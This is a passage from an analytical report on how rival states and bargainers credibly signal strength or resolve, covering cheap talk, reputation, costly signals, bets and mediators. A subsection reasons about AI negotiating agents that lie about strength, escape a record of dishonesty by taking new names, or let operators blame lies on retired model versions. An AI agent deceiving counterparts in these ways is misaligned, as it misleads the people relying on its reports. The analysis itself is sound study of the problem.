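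Showing strength, or exaggerating it, makes more sense when no fight is imminent and other parties are watching. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states in long peacetime competitions are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it can be duplicated and when the adversary may not be able to counter it. Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145* that a state that looks likely to win can attract allies and discourage its rivals' friends. His example is Soviet warships during the Cold War, which carried their missiles and antennas in plain view. American ships kept their missiles inside the hull and looked less impressive, although their technology was far superior.

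Other rivals can also give a state a reason to overstate its resolve. Fearon notes that if a concession in one dispute would invite demands from others, a leader may prefer a costly war to a reputation for giving way. He suggests that a small state such as Finland might fight a losing war against the Soviet Union to show that it would be hard to subjugate.

A state can reveal some of its strength and hide the rest. Holmes recommends revealing what a weapon can do, such as hitting ships at a given distance, while keeping the technical details secret. A rival can then be truthful about one part of its strength and misleading about another in the same report.

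## When unbacked statements still carry information

A learned nothing from B's free claim of strength because a weak B lost nothing by making it. The claim might be informative, even if still free to make, if lying could leave a weak B worse off than telling the truth. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) distinguishes a message that costs 100 dollars to send, which is a costly signal, from a free message that leads the listener to take 100 dollars from the sender, which is cheap talk. With cheap talk, only the listener's reaction can give the sender a reason to be honest.

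### Partly shared interests

Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) describes an employer who has a demanding job and an easy one to fill but doesn't know how able an applicant is. If able applicants would be bored in the easy job and less able ones would struggle in the demanding one, applicants have no reason to lie, so the employer can believe them. But if the demanding job pays so well that everyone wants it, the employer learns nothing from their claims. A weak B is like a less able applicant who wants the well-paid job.

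Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between, where the speaker wants the listener to be somewhat mistaken but not wildly so. They showed that the speaker then reports, in effect, only a range that contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

Suppose B is talking to an ally (the example is this report's own). The ally considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for B's win forecast. The ally will join the war more readily if B's chances look good, but will send too few troops if they look much better than they are. B therefore wants the ally to believe a forecast 0.1 above its true one, and considers errors above and below that figure equally bad.

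B can't credibly report an exact forecast. If the ally believed the figure, B would add 0.1, and if the ally then subtracted 0.1, B would add 0.2. But B can honestly say "poor" when its forecast is below 0.3 and "good" when it is above. The ally takes the middle of each range, so it estimates 0.15 after "poor" and 0.65 after "good". If B's true forecast is 0.2, it wants the ally to believe 0.3, and 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65. B would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "good" would exaggerate too much. Three different words could work if B wanted to add only 0.05, but no set of words would work if it wanted to add 0.25 or more.

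This doesn't carry over to rivals who divide the prize according to the odds they agree on. Each percentage point that B adds to A's estimate of B's chances gets B another percent of the prize, so B wants that estimate to be as high as possible. Cheap talk works better when rivals are unsure of what each other wants. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* models two sides that don't know each other's preferred policy, and finds that cheap talk can bring about peace. Two governments might learn from such talk that their aims are compatible, but they would be no closer to agreeing on who would win a war.

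### Worse terms for a better chance of a deal

Admitting weakness can benefit a bargainer if it makes a deal more likely. In *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) argue that a bargainer who sounds keen may get worse terms but has a better chance of a serious negotiation.

Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found this trade-off in millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of 100 dollars drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Chicago Policy Review's *Cheap Talk and the Economics of Negotiation* notes that even experienced sellers often choose round numbers, which seems odd if asking 198 dollars would bring better offers than asking 200. Backus and his co-authors explain that some sellers use a round price to show that they will take less in order to sell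 faster, and a patient seller has no reason to copy them.

People may also be more honest than these models assume. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman in which people who could talk gained more from trade than is theoretically possible when both sides have private information. Farrell and Rabin take this to mean that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. It would be risky to expect the same of governments preparing for war.

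Ramsay's *Cheap talk diplomacy, voluntary negotiations, and variable bargaining power* (2011) studies international crises using the idea that a party may accept worse terms in exchange for negotiations. In its model, two states talk and then choose either to fight at once or to bargain. In one equilibrium, the talk reveals information, coordinates what the states do next and changes the probability of war.

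Judging by the running example, such an arrangement would be demanding for a report of strength (the calculation is this report's own). Suppose that a B that admits weakness always gets its 20, while a B that claims strength gets 60 with probability q and otherwise fights. A weak B that claims strength expects 60q + 10(1 − q), which is at most 20 when q is at most 0.2. A strong B still has no reason to pose as weak. A can therefore believe both statements if at least four out of five claims of strength end in war. With q at 0.2, war comes 40% of the time, compared with 50% when A ignores B, and A averages 56 instead of 55.

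Once convinced that B is strong, A would do better to concede 60 and keep 40 than to fight for an expected 30. It would fight only if it expected B to attack anyway. B might likewise expect A to attack, and then neither could keep the peace by holding back. But it is hard to see why two rivals would have these expectations four times out of five and not the fifth time.

### Statements that provoke the listener

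In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied in private, as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany did nothing to back up the reply and did not stake its public reputation on it, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. Trager argues that Russia had reason to believe the reply because it was risky for Germany. A frustrated Russia could have allied itself with France, Germany's main enemy, and both governments understood this. Germany would not have taken that risk if it had cared little about Austria.

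In Trager's model, one state can threaten another over an action the second state is considering. The second state can give way, go ahead, or prepare for war, and once it has prepared, it may prefer to attack. A bluff can therefore start a war that the bluffer doesn't want. In his worked case, the second state initially thinks there is a 14% chance that the first would fight over the issue. A threat raises this to 31%, and silence lowers it to zero. The second state gives way 66% of the time after a threat and never without one.

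Threats stay informative only when there is a moderate risk that listeners will prepare for an attack instead of giving way. If listeners are very likely to give way, every state threatens, so the threats carry no information. The most resolved states prefer to say nothing and attack by surprise when listeners are very likely to prepare. Trager gives the example of Israel, which attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 without warning because a threat would most likely have led Iraq to mobilize its air defences.

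Trager reports that unbacked statements make war less likely in his simulations, in one case cutting the probability from 14% to 4%. But his figures for that case imply a slight increase, to about 16%, because 46% of states make a threat and 34% of the states that receive one prepare and attack. The 4% appears to leave out wars in which a prepared listener attacks a bluffer. Threats can therefore inform the listener without making peace more likely.

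Both sides in this model know the odds of victory, so a threat reveals resolve. A claim of strength is harder to make credible in the same way. In the earlier example where A could prepare, its preparations worked only against a strong B. If a claim of strength led A to prepare, it would hurt a strong B that told the truth and spare a weak B that lied. To keep a weak B honest, A would have to respond in a way that hurts weak rivals, such as fighting four times out of five.

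A speaker can also risk losing a good outcome without risking war. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2013), Trager considers a state that demands a full concession and so risks losing a compromise it could otherwise have had. A less resolved state won't take that chance, even though it never has to fight. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2011), he studies diplomats who show they are serious about one set of issues by admitting they would give way on another.

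Conceding one demand to make another more credible works less well when the private information is about strength. Suppose, in another of this report's own illustrations, that A and B have two separate disputes with the usual figures, and B is strong in one and weak in the other. If A believes what B says about which is which, an honest B gets 60 where it is strong and 20 where it is weak, for a total of 80. If B swaps its claims, it gets 60 where it is weak. Where it is strong, it can refuse A's offer of 20 and fight for an expected 50, for a total of 110. B loses little by falsely admitting weakness because it can still fight for what it seemed to concede.

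Historical evidence indicates that officials learn from diplomatic talk. Trager studied the Confidential Print, a collection of documents that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch. In *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (2016), he reports that about half of the inferences that British foreign policy leaders drew in documents between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters. The figure doesn't show how often those inferences were right, or whether talk persuaded anyone about the likely result of a war.

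### A reputation for honest reporting

A weak B might pass up a gain of 40 today if the lie would hurt it enough later. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, bases a theory of diplomacy on this motive. In her model, states face a series of disputes whose stakes vary. When a state is caught bluffing, others are less likely to believe it for a while, so it has to fight more often to get its way. Some states bluff anyway, when an issue is worth the risk of being caught but not worth a war.

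In this theory, other states disbelieve a state that has bluffed because they all expect bluffers to lose credibility for a time. Its reputation doesn't reflect a lasting trait, and Trager points out that a bluff reveals nothing about how the state will value the next issue. The arrangement depends on exactly what states expect. Kagotani and Trager showed that it collapses if a bluffer can regain credibility only by carrying out a threat. Honest diplomacy can also lead to more wars, because states with a good reputation will fight over more issues to protect it. Over a wide range of assumptions, this causes more wars than better communication prevents.

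In the running example, B gains little in each dispute from a reputation for honesty. (This calculation is also this report's own.) Suppose B faces a series of disputes and is equally likely to be weak or strong in each. If A believes B's reports, B gets 20 when weak and 60 when strong, an average of 40. If A ignores them, a weak B still gets 20 and a strong B fights for 50, an average of 35. Credibility is worth only 5 per dispute, while a weak B gains 40 from a successful lie. Even if every lie is discovered and A never believes B again, B does better by being honest only if it expects at least 8 more disputes. That minimum rises to 16 if half of all lies are discovered, and to 80 if only one in ten is.

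Lies about strength may rarely come to light. A bluff about resolve is exposed when the opponent stands firm and the bluffer backs down, but a claim of strength goes untested if the two sides settle. Even a war's result would be limited evidence, because a strong B loses 40% of the time. If A thought B equally likely to be weak or strong and then won, it should raise its estimate of the chance that B had been weak to only 67%. A would learn more from seeing B's army in action.

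The best statistical evidence on reputation concerns resolve. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) found that a country's past actions are closely connected to whether others later start disputes with it, even when the circumstances differ or leaders change. But a country that others expect to fight can still be distrusted when it describes its own army.

### Agents that can be copied, retrained or replaced

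An AI agent negotiating for a company or a government might face far more than 8 disputes, which should make a good reputation more valuable. The rest of this section is this report's own reasoning about whether that would keep the agent honest.

Suppose an operator runs a thousand copies of one agent, each in its own dispute. If their counterparts keep a single record for all the copies, a lie that gains 40 could, if exposed, make the operator lose 5 in each of the next thousand disputes, or 5,000 in all. This gives each copy a strong reason to be honest, provided that its objective includes the other copies' losses. But if copies can take new names, one that is caught lying can start again with a clean record.

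Once an operator retrains an agent, its past honest reports may be outdated evidence of how it behaves. But in Sartori's theory, a record of honesty matters because somebody stands to lose it, and an operator can still have that reason to be honest after retraining or even replacing the agent. An agent that expects to be replaced after the current dispute may have no such reason of its own.

Counterparts would therefore be safer attaching the reputation to the operator. Diplomacy has a similar ambiguity, since many scholars of international relations attribute reputations to states, while diplomats have often attributed them to individual diplomats. An operator could try to exploit the ambiguity by blaming a lie on a faulty version and retiring it. If counterparts accepted the excuse, the operator could lie again with the next version.

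A long record of honesty in small disputes is also weak evidence of honesty in a large one. If one prize were a hundred times the usual size, a successful lie would bring 4,000, as much as credibility is worth over 800 ordinary disputes, so an agent that had reported honestly for years could still have good reason to lie.

None of these arrangements works unless lies are discovered, and a peaceful settlement leaves an agent's forecast untested, just as it does a government's. Counterparts could audit some old reports once the facts were no longer sensitive, for example by comparing an agent's claims about its side's forces with later records. If audits exposed one lie in ten, a weak B would still need to expect 80 more disputes before honesty was in its interest. Agents that settle small commercial claims might well face that many, but two states close to war almost certainly would not.

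## Signals that cost something: spending, risk and bets on the outcome

A lie damages B's reputation only later, and only if somebody discovers the lie. B could instead make a sacrifice at the moment it claims to be strong. If the sacrifice is large enough to deter a weak B, A can believe any rival that makes it.

B's loss from sending the signal has to meet two conditions. A strong B must lose no more than it gains when A believes the signal, or it won't send it. A weak B must lose at least as much as it would gain, or it will send the signal too. When both conditions hold, only strong Bs send the signal, and game theorists call the result a *separating equilibrium*. Fearon lists five signals that states commonly use: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and creating domestic political penalties that leaders will suffer if their announcement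 proves false.

In the running example the two conditions conflict, because A's belief that B is strong is worth 40 to a weak B and only 10 to a strong one. A signal that costs both types the same would have to cost at most 10 for a strong B to send it and at least 40 to deter a weak B. If publicly burning 10 would convince A, a strong B would barely be willing to do it, while a weak B would gain 30. A would therefore learn nothing from the burning and would keep offering 20, so neither type would burn anything.

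No other amount would work better. A strong B gains less than a weak B from convincing A that it is strong, because it can fall back on a fight it will probably win. To distinguish a strong B from a weak one, a signal has to hurt the weak B at least four times as much.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

Costly signals are more likely to work when the secret is resolve. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A state *sinks costs* when it spends money that it can't recover whatever happens next. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer later if it doesn't carry out its threat, usually because the public will punish a leader who backs down (an *audience cost*).

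Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, restate the two mechanisms in a model with simple numbers. A defender holds something a challenger wants, worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one. War would reduce either type's payoff by 1.5, and either would win 60% of the time. Fighting is therefore worth 0.3 to the resolved defender and −1.02 to the unresolved one, which would rather give the thing up. Among challengers, 40% would stay away if they were sure the defender would resist.

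An unresolved defender that passes for resolved keeps a prize worth 0.8 in 40% of cases, a gain of 0.32. A resolved defender gains 1.08, because in the same 40% of cases it keeps a prize worth 3 instead of fighting a war worth 0.3. Any sunk cost between 0.32 and 1.08 will separate them, and the resolved defender does best to spend the minimum. The ranking of gains is reversed in the running example because a strong B minds fighting less than a weak B does but wants the prize no more.

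A resolved defender can convey the same information without giving anything up by tying its hands. Suppose the defender makes a public threat and would lose 0.53 if it abandoned that threat. An unresolved defender that bluffed would gain 0.8 in 40% of cases and lose 0.53 in the other 60%, so it would do no better than break even. The resolved defender never takes this loss, because it fights whenever a challenger attacks. This fits Fearon's finding that leaders do better on average by tying their hands. Nobody bluffs in either of his two games, and he admits that this is puzzling because real leaders sometimes do.

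Fearon also found that tying hands creates a greater risk of war. In Sawada and colleagues' model, if the penalty for backing down exceeds 1.02, even an unresolved defender would rather fight than do so. If certain resistance deterred two-thirds of challengers instead of 40%, an unresolved defender would gain on average by tying its hands, since it would keep the prize two-thirds of the time and fight a hopeless war the rest. If half of all defenders were resolved, war would occur in a third of cases. With sunk costs it would occur in only a sixth, because unresolved defenders would give way.

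Audience costs that are too small also cause wars, because they don't stop leaders from bluffing. Challengers therefore sometimes test a defender they suspect of bluffing, only to find that it meant its threat. According to Sawada and colleagues, there is fairly little evidence that real audience costs are large enough to bind leaders. Marc Trachtenberg, the historian who reread Jagow's letter, examined a dozen great-power crises and found hardly any in which audience costs played much of a role.

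In the model in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), the range of costs that can support informative signals shrinks as mistrust grows. This leaves fewer usable signals for the rivals who trust each other least, even though they need them most.

### Choosing the signal before learning the secret

Sawada and colleagues propose a cheaper arrangement, in which a defending state commits to a signalling rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule might require it to hold a military exercise if it turns out to be resolved and to do nothing otherwise. The exercise only has to look different from doing nothing. It doesn't have to be expensive, because an unresolved state can't choose to copy it. The defender saves money, and war is no more likely than with ordinary sunk costs.

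If the state is more likely than not to be resolved, the cheapest rule reverses the usual meaning of the signal. A resolved state does nothing, and an unresolved state pays a small cost that identifies it as unresolved. The unresolved state is worse off under this rule, but the rule saves money on average because the state is less likely to be unresolved.

A rule like this would also work for strength. If B committed, before learning its own strength, to burn 1 whenever it was strong, it would get 59 when strong and 20 when weak. That averages 39.5, compared with 35 when A ignores its claims, so B would gladly commit. But once B learned that it was weak, it could gain 39 by burning 1 anyway, so something has to make it follow the rule.

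Sawada and colleagues suggest laws and automated algorithms. They point to the American DEFCON system, which ties levels of threat to prearranged states of military readiness. During the Cuban missile crisis, the alert was wearing out large amounts of spare parts, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised against lowering readiness that day because the Russians would notice at once. An algorithm might be harder to overrule than a cabinet, but A would still need to know that B was really running it and had not fed it false figures about B's army, which is a problem of verification more than of cost.

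### When the signal changes the odds

Armies seldom spend money only to send a signal. Mobilizing costs money, but it also makes them likelier to win. Slantchev (2005) models both effects in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. One state holds a territory and decides how much to spend on defending it. A challenger sees this and either stays away or mobilizes too. If the challenger mobilizes, the holder can surrender the territory, attack or resist. If the holder resists, the challenger either backs down or attacks. Each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the forces mobilized, with a slight advantage to the defence. Only the challenger knows how much it values the territory, on a scale from 0 to 1.

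In one of Slantchev's examples, the holder values the territory at 0.6, and war would inflict losses of 0.2 on the holder and only 0.01 on the challenger. The holder spends 0.25 on defence. The outcome then depends on the challenger's private information.

| How much the challenger values the territory | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.36 | Stays away | The holder keeps the territory |
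| 0.36 to 0.55 | Mobilizes to fight, spending less than 0.50 | War |
| More than 0.55 | Mobilizes 0.50 | The holder surrenders the territory |

War occurs in 19% of cases, with no uncertainty remaining. Each challenger in the middle group mobilizes the amount that best suits its own valuation, so the holder can work out that valuation exactly. The holder knows that resistance means war but resists anyway, because these challengers haven't mobilized enough to make fighting worse for it than surrender. The holder learns the valuation only after settling its own defences. Had it known from the start that it faced a challenger with a valuation of 0.5, it would have spent about 0.37 on defence, and that challenger would have stayed away.

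Timing is a serious limit on costly signals. Conflict forecasts help rivals only if they arrive while both can still adjust, and signaling by preparing for war may use up that time.

Slantchev's model, unlike Fearon's, also allows successful bluffs. If war would cost the challenger 0.35 instead of 0.01, the holder spends only 0.07 and surrenders to any challenger that mobilizes 0.33. About 13% of those that mobilize would back down if the holder resisted. The holder doesn't resist, because the other 87% would fight and their mobilization has already reduced the holder's chance of winning. The holder could deter all bluffing by spending about 0.28, but that would cost more than it saved.

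Some preparations reduce the sender's losses in a war without changing who would win. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls these *reducible costs*, because the sender recovers part of the cost if it fights. In October 1962 Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo in Cuba. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received that report just before he wrote to Kennedy proposing a peaceful settlement. He also had two other alarming reports, one on the alert level of American forces and one on an imminent intervention in Cuba, so it is unclear how much the hospital report influenced him.

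Post and Sechser observe in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* that scholars still disagree about why mobilization persuades. Some think it puts a government's reputation at stake, and others think it shifts the balance of power. If the second explanation is right, mobilizing wouldn't help a strong B distinguish itself from a weak one. Suppose mobilizing cost B 15 and led A to concede 80 to any B that did it. A strong B would end up with 65 instead of 50, and a weak B with 65 instead of 20. As long as A concedes without a fight, any signal that costs both types the same is worth 30 more to a weak B.

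### Running a risk of war

A weak B and a strong B expect different results from a fight, so a signal that makes a fight more likely can separate them. Fearon thought that actions with a real risk of war could easily separate resolved states from less resolved ones, since resolved states fear that risk less.

Unbacked claims of strength were believable only if at least four in five led to war, and nothing obliged the rivals to fight those wars. A binding commitment would give them a reason to fight.

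Suppose that claiming strength commits B to fight with probability r and otherwise gets it 60. A weak B that makes the claim expects 60 − 50r, so r must again be at least 0.8 to deter it from lying. A strong B still accepts that risk because it expects 52. The commitment lowers the chance of war only from 50% to 40%, no more than the talk did.

The arrangement also fails if a bluffer can back out. Suppose a weak B could claim strength, wait to see whether it had to fight, and if so accept 20 at the last moment. It would then get 60 when lucky and 20 when unlucky, so it would claim strength at any r below 1.

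B might post a bond that it forfeits if it backs out. A bond of 10 is enough, because 20 minus 10 leaves 10, which is what a weak B expects from fighting. A larger bond adds nothing, because a bluffing B would go to war rather than forfeit it. Audience costs have the same limit. However angry the public would be at a retreat, a false claim of strength can't leave B worse off than going to war would.

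The probability r can also be the share of As who are hard-liners and never concede more than 20, whatever they believe about B, so no A has to choose at random. These hard-liners are like the challengers in Sawada and colleagues' model whom nothing deters. If fewer than 80% of As are hard-liners, a weak B will bluff.

Slantchev and Tarar count deliberate risks of this kind among the ways two rational but optimistic states end up at war. Each state doubts the other's confidence, and trying to prove its own may start the war. Fearon warned that a costly signal can even make war more likely.

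### Fighting a little

Rivals can also inform each other by fighting on a small scale. Before China's border war with India in 1962, Premier Zhou Enlai told colleagues that "to fight a bit" would make some people understand things more clearly. A side's willingness to take part in a limited clash may show its resolve, and the result may show its strength.

Results are noisy, though. Suppose A can start border clashes with B, and B has the same chance of winning each clash as it has of winning the whole war, which is 20% if it is weak and 60% if it is strong. One victory for B raises A's belief that B is strong from 50% to 75%, but A won't concede 60 until it is at least 80% sure. If B wins a second clash as well, A's belief rises to 90% and it concedes.

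If A follows this policy, war occurs 32% of the time instead of 50%. A's average result rises from 55 to 56, before counting the clashes. A therefore gains only if the clashes together do it less than 1 unit of damage, a tenth of the damage from a war. A weak B also wins both clashes 1 time in 25 and gets 60 that its strength doesn't justify. Real clashes can also escalate, and A can misjudge a strong B that holds back its best forces to keep them secret.

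### How people read costly signals

Theory assumes that the listener works out which types of sender could bear the signal's cost. Experiments suggest that people respond to cost, but not quite in that way.

Quek asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatened war over territory. Each person learned what kind of cost the threat carried and how large it was, from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. Besides sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs, Quek tested *instalment costs*, which the sender will keep paying whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.

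| Kind of cost | Average credibility at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs did not make threats more credible. Quek suggests that a small signal may reveal that the sender was unwilling to send a bigger one. High costs did increase credibility, although for instalment costs the increase over a free threat was too small to be statistically clear. Only reducible costs increased credibility at both low and high levels.

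The first column is somewhat suspect because its four threats all cost nothing, yet their average credibility ranges from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments, so wording seems to have mattered about as much as cost.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of the Israeli parliament for *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected the members' assessments of resolve, as they did the public's.

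Judging a stranger's threat in a survey is easier than giving something up because of it. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports controlled experiments in which senders with high resolve sank costs more often, as theory predicts. But receivers were no more likely to yield after a costly signal than without one.

People may also put more trust in a laborious promise when the effort conveys nothing about the sender. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) had people make promises that took more or less effort to send. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, although their senders were no more trustworthy. When Bradley asked, the recipients did not say that they thought laborious promises were more reliable.

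All this evidence concerns threats and promises. None of it tests whether an expensive signal changes a rival's estimate of who would win, which is the belief B needs to change.

### Betting on the forecast

A forecaster can put money behind a forecast. A *proper scoring rule* sets a reward or penalty by comparing a stated probability with what happens, so that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. The simplest one makes the penalty the square of the error. If B says it has a 0.6 chance of winning, the penalty is 0.16 if it wins (an error of 0.4) and 0.36 if it loses (an error of 0.6). A weak B that wins 20% of the time would pay 0.32 on average after saying 0.6, but only 0.16 after honestly saying 0.2.

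A scoring rule keeps forecasters honest only if they have no larger stake in what others believe, but a weak B gains 40 from A's mistake. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) studies a similar conflict in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast. If everyone knows that a participant has an outside interest, that participant can often win trust by making a costly move, and the price then reflects all the available information. If others are unsure whether the interest exists, and it would be large, trust breaks down. Trust should therefore be easier to establish between rival governments, which know what each other wants, than with a supposedly neutral analyst whom B might be paying.

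Suppose B has to back any claim of strength with a bet on itself, at the odds it claims. In a bet of size T at a claimed probability of 0.6, B collects 0.4T if it wins the war and pays 0.6T if it loses. On average, a strong B breaks even, while a weak B, which wins only one time in five, loses 0.4T.

But it loses this only if there is a war. A weak B that claims strength now expects 60 − r(50 + 0.4T), so it does at least as well by being honest if r(50 + 0.4T) is at least 40.

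| Size of the bet (T) | What B pays if it loses the war | Lowest r that keeps a weak B honest | Overall chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 100 | 60 | 0.44 | 22% |
| 400 | 240 | 0.19 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.09 | 4.4% |

Bets can therefore replace much of the risk of war, but not all of it. If r is zero, a weak B can sign a bet of any size and still collect its 60, because the bet is settled only if there is a war. As r approaches zero, the required stake becomes impractically large. At a 5% risk, B would have to put up 1,125, more than eleven times the value of the prize.

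The bluffer must still be unable to back out, and the bet makes backing out more tempting. When T is 100, a weak B expects to lose 30 by fighting, so it would rather forfeit a bond of up to 50 and accept A's 20. When T is 400, the bond has to be at least 170 to prevent this. Without such a bond, the bet would lead a weak B to surrender at the last moment and would never punish the lie.

B could also cancel the bet by making the opposite one elsewhere, so the stake deters lying only if B can't hedge it. If outsiders believed its claim of strength, a weak B could quietly bet against itself with them at the same odds and win back from them whatever it lost to A.

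A bet of fixed size penalizes a state for overstating its strength but not for understating it. If admitting weakness also required B to bet on itself, a strong B could claim a winning probability of 0.2 and get long odds on a war that it would win 60% of the time. With T at 100, it would gain 40 on average if war came. This would give strong rivals another reason to look weak, in addition to the wish some already have to surprise their opponents. A proper scoring rule avoids the problem by penalizing both overstatement and understatement.

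### Who would hold the stakes between AI agents

AI agents could negotiate such bets quickly, but somebody would have to hold the money and decide who had won. This looks manageable for two companies in a lawsuit, because the court announces a winner and a bank can hold the stakes, provided that the law allows the wager. Some cases also go to trial whatever anyone forecasts, which provides the necessary r. Bets on a war look harder to settle, because the war may end in a truce that both sides call a victory, and no court can make a government pay.

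In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative ideas is a related scheme in which the United States would place money, other assets or computing power in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its word. They see three difficulties with this, each of which also applies to a bet on a war.

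The first difficulty is deciding when to return the stake. An aggressive state could wait until the return date and then do as it liked, and a weak B could keep the peace until its bet expired. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and using them remotely, so that the owner could leave them there indefinitely. If the owner broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

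The second is the amount. A sum large enough to deter may be politically impossible, and AI might make a country so rich that today's large sums would seem trivial. In the running example, B would have to risk more than twice the value of the prize to bring the chance of war below 10%.

The third is theft, since a state with overwhelming power might simply take its assets back. A bet is slightly safer from this than a promise of restraint, because the side that owes the most has just lost a war. That side could still try to recover its stake before the fighting started.

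Agents might prefer to spend money or computing power outright, without a custodian. Patell and Guest are pessimistic about this, for the same reason that equal costs fail in the running example. A restrained state and an aggressive one both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one has more to gain because it also keeps its chance to dominate. It will therefore be willing to spend any amount that the restrained state would.

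Spending could credibly signal strength if it hurt weak agents much more than strong ones. This is plausible when strength is computing power, because losing a chip harms an agent less when it has many. If that harm is inversely proportional to the number of chips an agent owns, a strong agent would need about four times as many chips as a weak one to meet the two conditions. It would also have to give up chips it might need in the fight, which would make it weaker than it claimed to be.

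If strength consists of something else, such as knowledge of a flaw in the rival's defences, the strong agent may own no more chips than the weak one, and the rival learns nothing from seeing it destroy them. A weak agent with a rich operator could outspend a strong agent with a poor one. A difficult task that only a strong agent could finish with few resources would distinguish the two much better than destroying chips. The rival could then judge the finished work directly, and would hardly need to know how much the agent had used to produce it.

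## Peace talks and confidential mediators

Rivals who can't send a convincing signal could change the way they negotiate. They could exchange offers for months, reveal their secrets a little at a time or talk through a third party. The possible procedures are endless, so nobody can check one by one whether any would keep a weak B honest about its strength.

The *revelation principle*, which the economist Roger Myerson published in 1979, gets around this problem. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, each side could instead privately tell a machine how strong it is, and the machine could make the moves that a side of that strength would have made. The outcome would be the same. Neither side would gain by lying, because a lie would only make the machine bargain as if the side had a different strength, and the side could have done that itself in the original procedure. Honest reports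 to a machine can therefore achieve anything that another procedure can, so if no such machine can guarantee peace, no form of diplomacy can.

In the running example, A ignored B's claims and offered 20, which a weak B accepted and a strong B refused. In the equivalent machine, B reports its strength, receiving 20 if it reports "weak" and going to war if it reports "strong". A weak B reports honestly because 20 is better than a fight worth 10, and a strong B does so because a fight worth 50 is better than 20. Honest reports are easy to get if every claim of strength leads to war, but difficult to get with less war.

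### When a procedure can guarantee peace

In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay applied the principle to every procedure in which either side can reject a settlement and fight. They found that the prospects for peace depend on what information the two sides are hiding.

If the sides hide only their costs of fighting, some procedure can always guarantee peace. Suppose everyone knows that A would win with probability 0.6. A neutral party can propose a 60–40 split in A's favor, and neither side could expect more from a war, however little it minds the costs. In Fearon's model, A could also have had peace on such terms, but it preferred to risk war for a larger share.

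The neutral proposal works because it doesn't depend on what either side is hiding. If war never happens, a side must expect the same share whatever it is hiding, since otherwise it would always make the report that brought the most. A state can therefore profit from its resolve only where there is some risk of war. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu, 2021) finds that audience costs don't change this. A mediator determined to prevent war still can't punish leaders for anything they say.

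Hidden strength is a harder obstacle because there are no agreed odds of victory on which to base a settlement. Fey and Ramsay's example is the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they didn't know how well its forces would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

The strongest type of each side expects to do well against an average opponent, so it will fight unless it gets a generous share. Weaker types can claim to be just as strong, and nothing deters them if war never happens, so they must get the same generous share. Peace is therefore certain only if the prize is large enough to satisfy both sides' strongest types. Let P_A be the strongest A's chance of beating an average B, and P_B the strongest B's chance of beating an average A. Some procedure can guarantee peace if and only if P_A + P_B is no more than 1 + c_A + c_B.

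The running example, with its two forecasts of 0.6, is exactly at this limit. A neutral party could barely keep the peace by proposing an even split, with war as the only alternative, and would not need to ask B anything. If fighting cost each side 9 instead of 10, A and a strong B would each insist on 51, and no procedure could guarantee peace unless an outsider added 2 to the prize. Fey and Ramsay note that when the costs of war are low, the necessary subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

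### Why long negotiations can end like ultimatums

The side that chooses the procedure may not want one that guarantees peace. In the running example, A would rather demand 90 and risk war than accept an even split. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, proved that a side facing an opponent that has private information cannot do better than to make the right ultimatum.

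They also found that other procedures tend to end as an ultimatum would. If only one side has a secret, neither side acts at random, and the procedure itself involves no chance, then every type that settles must get the same share, because a type with a worse deal would otherwise copy one with a better deal. Types too strong to accept that share fight and the weaker ones settle, as if the other side had made one take-it-or-leave-it offer, so further offers and counteroffers can't separate the types any more finely.

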